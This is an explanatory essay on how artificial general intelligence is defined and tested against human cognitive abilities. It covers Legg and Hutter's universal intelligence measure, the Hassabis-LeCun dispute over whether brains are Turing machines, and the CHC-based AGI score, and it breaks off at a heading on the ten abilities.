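# Defining Artificial General Intelligence by Human Cognitive Abilities: The Tests and the Problem of Knowing When the Threshold Is Crossed

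## What artificial general intelligence means and why people became the yardstick

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a human's. Most earlier AI programs were narrow. A chess program, for example, could only play chess. The large language models behind today's chatbots can do many kinds of work, and some of their builders think that AGI has arrived or nearly has. Others think it is years away. The disagreement comes partly from the term itself, which has no agreed definition, as Fletcher and Khan (2026) observe in *Pathways to AGI*, even though it now appears in company charters, investment agreements and court filings.

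### Where the term came from

In 1997 Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, wrote a paper about future arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He feared that fully automated factories and armies would make war between equal powers more likely. He called the technology that could run them advanced artificial general intelligence, and defined it as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that can stand in for a human intelligence anywhere in "industrial or military operations". His examples run from managing a mine to planning a battle. Such a system had to be able to replace a human brain on the job, but it did not have to be conscious or resemble one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military", which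 makes it sound more like a theory of the mind than it was.

The people who popularized the term had not read Gubrud. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. As Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001, while Goertzel remembers it as about 2002. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but its opposite, "weak AI", seemed too dismissive a label for a machine like the chess computer Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel also liked that the new term echoed the g factor, the "general intelligence"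 that IQ tests aim to measure.

In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin admitted that general intelligence is "not a fully well-defined term". Loosely, they meant systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve new ones. Their description doesn't mention human beings. It focuses on the variety of problems a machine can handle, whereas Gubrud had compared machines with the brain and the jobs it does. Wang and Goertzel took the same approach as the preface in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later collection, and used AGI as the name of a research field that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability.

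Goertzel saw a weakness in his own title, because every real system is better at some problems than at others, so none is totally general. "General" therefore has to mean general enough by some standard, and the later definitions use different standards.

### Four families of definition

IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* reports that a 2023 Google DeepMind paper surveyed the literature and found seven kinds of definition. One equates AGI with consciousness, which is a separate question from ability. Another equates it with passing for human in conversation, which is better treated as a test. Most of the remaining definitions fall into four families.

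Under a cognitive definition, a system is AGI when it matches the full range of human cognitive abilities. Testers assess faculties, which are broad mental abilities such as memory, reasoning or attention, whether or not anyone would pay for the result. A milder definition published by Google DeepMind, and quoted by Fletcher and Khan, describes AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, says "all" rather than "most". A system that could do everything except learn from experience might meet the milder definition but would fail the stricter one.

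Economic definitions of AGI are based on jobs. OpenAI counts a system as AGI when it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and leaked documents reportedly tied the term to $100 billion in profits. These definitions don't require a theory of the mind, because the labour market already supplies a list of tasks and a price for each. But prices reflect much besides ability. A system may earn little because the law bars it from practising medicine, or a great deal because it is cheap. Burnell and colleagues regard economic and cognitive approaches as complementary, because trials on real workflows help to predict economic effects and cognitive tests help to explain why a system fails.

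Other researchers define intelligence mainly in terms of learning. François Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and Pei Wang as the capacity to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. Fletcher and Khan, who summarise both definitions, explain Chollet's reasoning. With enough data and tuning, developers can get a high score on any task they know about, so the score is little guide to how the system would cope with an unfamiliar one. Suppose two systems play a new card game equally well, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but almost anyone would call the quick learner more intelligent. Cognitive definitions include learning as one faculty among several.

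The most abstract family does without people altogether. Legg, the researcher who had proposed the name, and Marcus Hutter collected some seventy definitions of intelligence from psychology and AI. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their reason for wanting a range, which they had set out in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, was that coping with one fixed and familiar environment takes no intelligence; an agent has to handle possibilities that nobody could wholly anticipate. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

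Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every computable environment μ

Here π is the agent, meaning anything that observes and acts. An environment μ is any world that a computer program could simulate, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in it. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler worlds more weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) informally describes the measure as a sum of how well the agent does everywhere, with simpler environments counting more. By construction, the highest score goes to AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter described in 2000, as *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) recounts.

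Wang includes scarce resources in his definition of intelligence, but Legg and Hutter call adding resource limits to a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". They would count an agent that succeeds by enormous brute-force calculation as intelligent, which is doubtful under Wang's definition.

No one can evaluate the formula in practice, because no program can compute K for every environment and no one can run an agent through infinitely many worlds. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the measure is a theoretical definition, unsuited to evaluating real agents directly. This partly explains why people became the yardstick, since testers can give the same tasks to a machine and to a few hundred adults. Legg himself co-authored the 2026 paper in which Burnell and colleagues propose to do that.

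### The brain as existence proof

In a conversation published as *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis defines AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". His further reason for choosing people is that the human brain is the only "existence proof" we know of, perhaps in the universe, that general intelligence is possible. Minds that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent the scientific method, telescopes and jets. Hassabis concludes that nobody can be certain of having built a fully general system until it matches everything the brain's architecture is known to be capable of. He also supports the definition with a theoretical argument that the brain approximates a universal computer.

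He means "all" literally. He told a journalist on stage at Davos that the definition covers the highest human creativity, such as producing a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, as he says Picasso and Mozart did (Kantrowitz, *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*). Solving a problem someone else has posed is not enough. He also included physical intelligence, the control elite athletes have over their bodies. In February 2026 he told an audience in New Delhi that his definition had never changed (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

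Kantrowitz objected that most people would call such a machine superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed because individual humans have come up with new theories. He reserves "superintelligence" for feats beyond any human brain, such as thinking in fourteen dimensions. His answer works for each ability separately, but Einstein did not found a school of painting, and a machine that could do all of these things would surpass every person who has ever lived. Hassabis is comparing the machine with the best that human brains have collectively produced, which is a coherent standard but a much higher one than "human-level AI" suggests.

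The existence proof also establishes that general intelligence is possible, and it makes a complete match with people strong evidence of generality, but it does not show that a system must match people everywhere to be general. Birds proved that heavy bodies could fly, yet aeroplanes fly without being able to perch on a branch. With only one example to study, nobody can tell which human abilities are part of general intelligence and which are accidents of the species. Burnell and colleagues concede that some aspects of human cognition will probably turn out not to matter for artificial systems, and they point out that machines already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings by laser ranging.

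So the definition is strict enough that any system meeting it would almost certainly deserve to be called AGI, though it might also exclude some systems that deserve the name. Hassabis seems to accept that risk because he wants the field to be "really scientific and sure" before anyone announces AGI.

### What the cognitive definition leaves open

A test for artificial general intelligence still requires a list of abilities, and these lists differ even within one company. Hassabis puts creativity near the top of his. Burnell and colleagues, from his laboratory, do not list it separately among their ten faculties, partly because they doubt that testers can isolate it and score it objectively.

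Using people as the yardstick also requires deciding whose level the machine must reach. Fletcher and Khan point out that "human" could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, the average of everyone, or all of humanity working together. For example, a chess program that beats the average adult may still lose to every member of a local chess club.

A system's scores on each faculty make up its cognitive profile, and an aggregation rule turns that profile into a single number or a verdict. A hypothetical system that scores 100 on nine faculties and 10 on learning would get a near-perfect 91 under a rule that averages the scores, but only 10 under a rule that takes the lowest. Experiments could help researchers choose a rule by showing how much a weak faculty hurts performance in real work, but Burnell and colleagues say that researchers have yet to establish those links.

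Finally, the obvious candidates to check whether a system has reached AGI have a stake in the result. Many of the definitions come from the companies that sell the systems, as Fletcher and Khan note, and a company's definition tends to reflect the features of its own model. A firm may gain prestige by declaring AGI early, or may profit by delaying the declaration if it would change a contract. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results.

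### The basic tools of measurement

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as 100 algebra problems with a point for each correct answer. It is saturated when the best systems all score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. If three systems get 99, 99 and 100 on the algebra problems, testers can't reliably rank them and need harder problems.

A raw score means little without a human baseline, which is the scores of a stated group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. If 500 adults average 60 on the algebra problems with only pencil and paper, a system that scores 80 has beaten their average, provided it had no calculator either. Burnell and colleagues ask that people and systems get the same instructions, answer formats and access to tools.

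Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. A model that trained on a web page containing all 100 solutions to a test may get full marks the way a student with a stolen answer sheet does. The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose items the testers keep private, such as a second set of 100 problems that has never been online. Burnell and colleagues judge existing benchmarks inadequate partly because many of the good ones are public. However, outsiders cannot inspect private questions, which makes an independent audit more important.

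Language models are seldom tested on their own. Software called a harness supplies a model's instructions, tools and memory, and changing the harness can change the score. Burnell and colleagues compare this to deciding that a person has become more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often keep its inner workings secret and its parts may not be separable. But if the harness includes web search, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of looking things up. A common harness helps when comparing systems. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe one example, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose developers built a single standard harness for nine benchmarks.

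An AI system is jagged when it is far better than people at some cognitive abilities and far worse at others. Hassabis's example is a system that solves Mathematical Olympiad problems but makes mistakes in elementary maths when someone rephrases the question. Fletcher and Khan give the more extreme example of Google's search engine, which has been better than any individual human at recalling facts for at least a decade, though nobody has called it AGI. People are uneven too, but anyone who can prove a difficult theorem can usually add up a bill, so examiners can infer a good deal about a person from a few results. They can't safely do this with a jagged system, so they have to test each ability separately.

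## The argument that the human mind is a general-purpose computer

Hassabis also has a theoretical reason for using people as the standard. In December 2025 he argued that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, and that brains are therefore extremely general. He was answering Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, and who had called general intelligence an illusion. A machine that matches the human mind would be general if Hassabis is right, but only as specialised as people are if LeCun is right.

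### Turing's model of a person calculating

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, wanted to determine which numbers a person could calculate by following rules. He compared a man doing a calculation to a machine with a finite number of internal conditions, reasoning that human memory is limited.

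The machine has a tape, which stands in for paper and is divided into squares that are either blank or hold one symbol. The machine reads one square at a time. Its current condition and the symbol on that square determine what it does next. It can write a symbol, erase one, move one square left or right, and change its condition. Some of the symbols make up the answer, and the rest are rough notes that the machine may erase later. A person doing long division works similarly, looking at a digit, remembering a remainder, writing something down and moving along. Turing claimed that these operations include all the ones people use to compute a number.

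His first example is a machine that prints alternating 0s and 1s forever. It needs four conditions, labelled A to D in the table below.

| Condition | What the machine does | Next condition |
|---|---|---|
| A | Prints 0 and moves one square right | B |
| B | Moves one square right | C |
| C | Prints 1 and moves one square right | D |
| D | Moves one square right | A |

The blank squares between the digits leave room for rough notes, though this machine doesn't need any.

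A table of rules like this one is itself a string of symbols, so another machine can read it. Turing showed how to write any such table in a standard form and convert it into a single whole number. For the machine above, one such number has 47 digits. He then described a universal machine, which reads the rules of any other machine from the start of its tape and carries them out one by one, so it computes whatever the other machine would. A laptop also stores its programs as data, so it can switch from playing chess to doing the payroll without being rewired.

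A universal machine can compute whatever any other machine can compute, but some problems are beyond all machines. Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every set of rules, whether a machine following those rules will go on printing digits for ever. More speed or memory would not help.

### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

The logician Alonzo Church had just defined calculation in a very different way, and Turing showed that the two definitions were equivalent. Their agreement is one reason most logicians accept the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any "effective" method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, an effective method consists of a finite number of exact instructions and gives the result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil,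 without insight or ingenuity. Long division is an effective method, but nobody has written down an effective method for thinking of a good title for a novel.

The claim is a thesis rather than a theorem because "effective" began as an informal idea, and no proof can show that a formal definition captures an informal idea perfectly.

The Church-Turing thesis concerns what people can calculate by following rules mechanically. It leaves open whether everything else a brain does is also computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers of mind often misunderstand the thesis. Turing modeled his machine on a person calculating on paper, so a patient person with enough paper can run any Turing machine's program. The claim that a Turing machine can do whatever a person can, including things that take insight, may well be true, but it needs a separate argument.

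### Hassabis's argument

The dispute began on a podcast. As The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* recounts, LeCun said that the concept makes no sense, because people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. His posts are short, but the reasoning runs roughly like this:

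1. A system is general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.
2. A Turing machine has such an architecture.
3. The human brain is approximately a Turing machine. So are foundation models, the large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses.
4. Therefore the human brain is general, and foundation models could be too.

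Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning to solve. He also grants that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, may not play perfect chess, since he has a finite memory and limited time for each move. But Hassabis is impressed that human brains could invent chess in the first place.

The third premise includes the word "approximately" because Turing's machine has an unlimited tape, while every brain and laptop has finite memory. Paper helps a person get around this limit. A language model that works through a problem in writing gets similar help from its own text, until that text fills its context window.

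The third premise also combines two claims. The first, that a brain can do whatever a Turing machine can, would make people general, and Turing's paper nearly establishes it. The second, that a Turing machine can do whatever a brain can, is much more controversial, but Hassabis needs it to argue that a computer could match the human mind.

### Running a program and learning one

Turing's result does not by itself establish the second premise. Turing proved that a universal machine can run any program that someone writes on its tape, but Hassabis is talking about learning, where nobody supplies the program.

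A new laptop with no software is universal, up to the limits of its memory, but it can't learn anything or solve any problem. If its owner installed a learning program, any intelligence it gained would come from the program, because the laptop was just as universal before.

A person who can follow a program cannot necessarily invent it, learn it from experience or understand it. Suppose a chess program checks a million positions a second, and a person with a pencil needs one minute to check each position. The person could run the program by hand, but would take almost two years to do what the computer does in one second. The person would then make an excellent move without knowing why it was good.

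Even with unlimited resources, no single program can learn everything computable. For any program that learns to predict the next digit in sequences of 0s and 1s, someone could write a second program that runs the first, waits for its prediction and then prints the other digit. The second program's output is a computable sequence, but the first program gets every digit of it wrong, however many digits it has already seen. If the brain is a computer, there is in principle a sequence like this for every human being.

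Hassabis could answer that he was describing an architecture, not a particular program. For every computable sequence, some program predicts it correctly, and a universal machine could run that program, but the same is true of a laptop with no software.

His own assessment of current AI implies that universality isn't enough for AGI. He had counted foundation models among the approximate Turing machines, yet in January 2026, about a month after the exchange with LeCun, he said at Davos that today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported.

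The physicist David Deutsch has tried to close the gap between running a program and understanding it. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers", who could in principle understand anything that can be understood. On this view, a brain that can't cope with a theory lacks only speed and memory, which notebooks and computers can supply. If Deutsch is right, people are general in a much more interesting sense than laptops are. His main evidence is the progress of science so far, but that record consists of problems people have solved, so it can't show whether there are others they could never formulate.

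### LeCun's case that people are specialised

LeCun thinks there are many such problems. At a summit in New Delhi in 2026, he said that people seem general to themselves because they can imagine only the problems they are able to understand (Hindustan Times, *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*). He gave route planning, chess and solving equations as examples of things that computers do far better than people. He thinks human brains are bad at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

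He developed the point with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since writing a program that beats him is no longer especially difficult. They also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks people find easy, such as walking, are hard for computers, while some tasks people find hard are easy for them. Their explanation is that evolution made people good at whatever their survival depended on. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is in itself.

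In an earlier interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, LeCun described a thought experiment. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose that someone cut these fibres in an infant and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. The brain would receive the same information as before, but signals from neighbouring points in the world would now reach distant parts of the visual cortex, where neurons connect mainly to their neighbours. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

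Nobody has done this experiment, so LeCun's answer is only a prediction, though a plausible one. It also shows how far apart he and Hassabis are. Unscrambling the image takes only a table with a million entries. A person with the table could do it on paper in about twelve days, at one entry per second, so a human can compute the function. But if LeCun is right, a human visual system could not learn to see through the scrambling.

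Brain injuries also provide evidence of specialisation. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces after an injury but can still recognise most other objects. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on modules, which are fast, automatic systems with little access to the rest of what a person knows. This would explain why two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal.

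However, Fodor did not think the whole mind was like this. He thought reasoning and forming beliefs draw on anything a person knows. A system with specialised parts can also still be universal. Many laptops contain a graphics chip, and they can run any program that fits in their memory.

### Counting the functions a brain can't compute

In the same interview LeCun gave what he called a "quasi-mathematical demonstration" that people are specialised. It concerns yes-or-no questions about a pattern of bits, such as whether an image contains a cat. A rule that gives an answer for every possible pattern is called a Boolean function. With n bits there are 2^n patterns, and a function can answer yes or no to each independently, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. Two bits allow 16 functions and three bits allow 256, while for ten bits the number of functions has 309 digits.

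LeCun asked his interviewer to imagine that each of the one million fibres from one eye is either on or off. The fibres can then form 2^1,000,000 patterns, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) functions that assign a yes or no to each pattern. The visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions, and LeCun concluded that people are "ridiculously specialized". In the interview he gave the number of patterns as the number of functions, and the correct, larger number strengthens his point.

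This argument can't help anyone distinguish a general system from a narrow one, because it applies to every machine that anyone could build. A device with S bits of memory has only 2^S possible states, so changing its memory can switch it between at most 2^S functions. To cover every function of a million bits, it would need 2^1,000,000 bits of memory. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms, so even a computer the size of a galaxy would be ridiculously specialised by this standard.

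Nearly all of these functions are also useless. Like long lists of coin tosses, they have no pattern to discover. Being unable to memorise them doesn't seem to make a mind less general. Chess is better evidence for LeCun, since it has simple rules and plenty of structure, and machines play it much better than people.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to a related result, the no-free-lunch theorem, which they take from a 1997 paper by David Wolpert and William Macready. They summarise it as the claim that no single algorithm works best for every problem. For learning from examples, the result goes further. Every learner does equally well on cases it hasn't seen, when performance is averaged over all possible functions with equal weight.

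A problem with two input bits has four cases (00, 01, 10 and 11) and 16 functions, few enough to check by hand. Suppose a learner sees the correct answers for the first three cases and has to guess the fourth. Whatever those answers are, exactly two functions fit them, and those two disagree about the fourth case. The table shows four of the eight possible sets of answers.

| Answers seen for 00, 01 and 10 | Function that fits if the answer for 11 is 0 | Function that fits if the answer for 11 is 1 |
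|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Always 0 | 1 only if both bits are 1 (AND) |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 if exactly one bit is 1 (XOR) | 1 if at least one bit is 1 (OR) |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 only if both bits are 0 (NOR) | 1 if the bits are the same (XNOR) |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 unless both bits are 1 (NAND) | Always 1 |

The learner's guess is right for one function in each row and wrong for the other. The remaining four rows work the same way, so the learner is right for eight of the 16 functions, or 50%. A program that looks for elegant rules and one that always guesses 0 both score 50%.

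This depends on giving all 16 functions equal weight. In a world where the right answer was nearly always AND or OR, a learner that guessed 1 for the last case would nearly always be correct. The real world has regularities too. Objects usually stay where they are, and neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar colours. A learner whose assumptions match such regularities will do better than one whose assumptions don't.

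Every successful learner must therefore favour some kinds of problem over others, as Hassabis concedes. But the theorem doesn't show that the favoured kinds must be few. Assumptions about objects and space help with driving, surgery, carpentry and many other tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against definitions of AGI that cover everything computable, and it has some force against such definitions. A cognitive definition requires only the abilities of the human mind, and humans show that a finite system can have them.

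### General and universal intelligence

Hassabis drew on an established distinction when he accused LeCun of mixing up "general" and "universal". Legg and Hutter's formula measures universal intelligence, which covers every computable environment.

*Universal Intelligence* argues for a measure of intelligence that doesn't refer to people. An IQ score compares a person with a group of other people. That would work badly for machines, because some may be many orders of magnitude better than others and because the comparison group would change whenever technology improved. Human tests can also pick the wrong tasks. Memorising digits and doing arithmetic once seemed to be hallmarks of intelligence, but both are trivial for a computer.

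The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to the formula because the formula gives simpler environments more weight. A learner that has seen the answers 0, 0, 0 in the two-bit problem has to choose between "always 0" and AND. Under equal weights, neither guess is better. But if "always 0" has the shorter description and therefore more weight, a learner that guesses 0 will get a higher score.

Legg and Hutter justify this preference with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best one. They note that a widely used intelligence test, Raven's progressive matrices, already depends on it. In that test, a person picks the next shape in a sequence, and the correct answer is the one that continues the simplest pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions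 in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that principle, there must be some other reason for weighting one environment above another, because equal weights would make the learners tie again.

Hassabis's "general" has the same scope as "universal", since both cover everything computable. But Legg and Hutter score how well an agent would actually do, while Hassabis asks what an architecture could learn with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people are neither universal nor general. They think it is far from obvious that the brain is roughly a Turing machine. Even if it is, they argue, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

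So Hassabis is right that these are different ideas, and LeCun's examples don't refute a claim about unlimited resources. But nobody has unlimited resources, and an employer who wants to know whether an AI system can do a job this week learns nothing from the fact that the system could eventually do it with infinite memory.

### Whether the brain computes at all

Some critics doubt that the brain is a computer in any useful sense. In 2012, for the centenary of Turing's birth, *Nature* published a set of short essays on whether the brain is a good model for machine intelligence. Hassabis urged AI researchers to learn from the brain's algorithms. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought researchers had reached a dead end by modelling brains on computers and computers on brains. He worried that the comparison hides better ways of understanding both. His criticism of this research strategy doesn't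 imply that a machine could never be intelligent.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith do draw that conclusion, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in steps, which amount to this:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
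3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Such a model of a complex system is mathematically impossible.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, finds the fourth step unproven. Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to the kind of impossibility proof Turing gave, but they don't prove it. They show at most that today's mathematics can't model such systems. To rule out future methods, they cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

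He also rejects the second step. Emulating a brain means copying its internal workings, perhaps in great detail, while simulating it, as Rapaport uses the word, requires only producing the same outputs for the same inputs, by any method. Most AI researchers would be satisfied with simulation. An exact copy would also raise the question of whose brain to copy, since people differ and any system within the human range would be enough.

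Rapaport's last objection is that Landgrebe and Smith expect too much of a machine. They want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that comes from a mathematical proof. Human drivers don't have it, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement. People get by with incomplete models of the world, and he sees no reason why a machine couldn't.

These replies are convincing, but they don't show that all human thought is computable. In *Will AI Succeed?* Rapaport makes the more modest claim that nobody has produced a generally accepted proof that any aspect of cognition is not computable. He means a proof accepted the way logicians accept Turing's proofs about machines. That leaves open the possibility of AGI, which is enough to start testing for it.

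If Landgrebe and Smith were right, no computer could match people. But people would be no less general, because they could still run any program with pencil and paper.

### Adaptability as a replacement for AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues would rather give up the term AGI. They say that a good definition has to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. In their view Hassabis's definition fails on consistency, because it claims to be general but covers only what humans can do, and only cognitive tasks at that. (They quote an older version, which asks for "pretty much any" human cognitive task. He has since included physical intelligence.)

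This complaint is mostly about the word "general". If Hassabis called his goal "human-breadth AI", the inconsistency would disappear and the tests would stay the same. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the name of a field's goal matters, and that a field aiming to imitate people may neglect useful things people can't do. That is a reasonable worry about research priorities, but it doesn't make the human standard less clear.

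Their alternative is "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. It doesn't have to be good at everything at once. They would measure this intelligence by how quickly a system learns new skills, which is close to Chollet's idea of learning efficiency.

They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. Google DeepMind made its breakthrough with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, by concentrating on a single scientific problem. Training one model on several tasks can help if the tasks have a common structure, but it can hurt if they compete for the model's limited capacity. They therefore doubt that an AI built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would be the best at either, unless it had separate specialised parts. But a system made of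 such parts could pass a test of broad ability, because the examiner sees only what the whole system can do.

The proposal also leaves much of the old testing problem unsolved. It deliberately leaves useful tasks undefined, so it isn't clear what a system should have to learn. The choice of tasks affects the score, because a system that learns one group of tasks quickly may be slow on another. The definition also still covers "any task humans can do", so anyone who wanted to test a system against it would need a list of human abilities and human scores for comparison, as Hassabis does.

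### What this means for designing a test

Testing a system for universality would be pointless, because an ordinary phone is already universal up to the limits of its memory, and no finite exam could prove that a system can compute everything computable.

The theory is more useful as a guide to setting the conditions of a test. Two universal computers can run the same programs if they have enough time and memory, so in practice they differ in their resources and the programs they already have. Testers therefore have to fix the time limit, the tools and the amount of practice. Most adults can repeat only about seven digits after hearing them once, but with a notepad they can manage hundreds. Software that lets an AI system save notes gives it the same advantage.

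The gap between running a program and learning one also supports Chollet's case for testing systems on unfamiliar tasks.

The no-free-lunch theorem limits how far anyone can generalise from a test score. Good results on one set of tasks are evidence about similar tasks, but they support predictions about other tasks only if the same assumptions hold there. Someone therefore has to specify which tasks the test is meant to represent. Under a cognitive definition, that list has to come from research on what human minds do, since it can't be derived from Turing's mathematics or from the claim that brains are computers. Psychologists have been compiling such lists for more than a century to test people.

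## Scoring AI on ten abilities taken from human intelligence tests

In October 2025 a group of 33 researchers turned one of these lists into an exam for AI systems. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. His co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and Kevin McGrew, who designs intelligence tests for people. The researchers divide the adult's mind into ten abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI Score". A system needs 100% to count as AGI. In the revised version of December 2025, GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%.

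### How psychologists arrived at the list

The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory starts from the observation that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common.

Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining such patterns with a few hidden variables, called factors. Suppose 1,000 adults take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and shape puzzles. A psychologist calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 if the scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The correlation is 0.72 for vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.63 for vocabulary and puzzles, and 0.56 for arithmetic and puzzles. A single factor can explain all three numbers if its correlation with the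 test scores is 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for puzzles. These correlations with the factor are called loadings, and multiplying the loadings of any two tests gives the correlation between them (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for vocabulary and arithmetic). A factor that runs through a whole collection of tests is called the general factor, or g.

One factor rarely explains all the correlations between tests. If the psychologist adds a test of synonyms with a loading of 0.8, its correlation with the vocabulary test should also be 0.72. If the correlation is actually 0.85, the two tests must have something else in common, presumably knowledge of words. Clusters of tests with this extra overlap are the evidence for broad abilities, such as acquired knowledge, reasoning about new problems and processing speed. Each broad ability covers several narrow ones, such as repeating a string of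 digits.

According to *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings*, Carroll published a synthesis of hundreds of data sets in 1993 and arranged the results in three levels, with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists have kept revising the number of abilities. Carroll listed eight broad abilities, according to *Giftedness*. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that a later list by McGrew had 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones.

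The three psychologists for whom Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is named never agreed about g, the general factor of intelligence. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that the test designer Richard Woodcock negotiated the name in 1999 because people working on two commercial intelligence tests needed a common term for the ideas behind them. Carroll suspected that g reflected something biological that makes a brain process information quickly and efficiently, though he admitted it might be a "mathematical artifact". Horn considered it a statistical abstraction that corresponds to nothing in the brain. Cattell preferred several general capacities, including memory and speed. McGrew, who worked with both Carroll and Horn, now wants psychologists to say "CHC theories" in the plural.

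An AI exam can avoid most of this dispute by using only the broad abilities, on which the theories largely agree. The dispute still affects how much a total score means. If Horn was right, no single quantity underlies the ten abilities even in people, and adding up the scores is only a convenience.

Other psychologists doubt the evidence for the list itself. Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to two critiques from 2019, one by John Wasserman and one by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, but don't answer them. McGrew does answer the common objection that the theory and the Woodcock-Johnson intelligence tests were used to justify each other. The tests' designers used the theory to decide what to include, then cited people's scores as evidence for the theory. McGrew, who worked on the tests himself, accepts the gist of this criticism for the early years but calls it moot today, since many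 other researchers have examined the theory. One study of data from more than 3,900 people supported the theory's classification of 65 of 66 subtests from six test batteries.

His reply is only partly convincing. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that almost all the major intelligence tests of recent decades are based on CHC theory, explicitly or implicitly. Scores on such tests can show that the abilities on the list are distinct, but they are unlikely to reveal an ability that the list omits. Carroll's data sets are better evidence because researchers collected them before CHC theory existed.

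### The ten abilities

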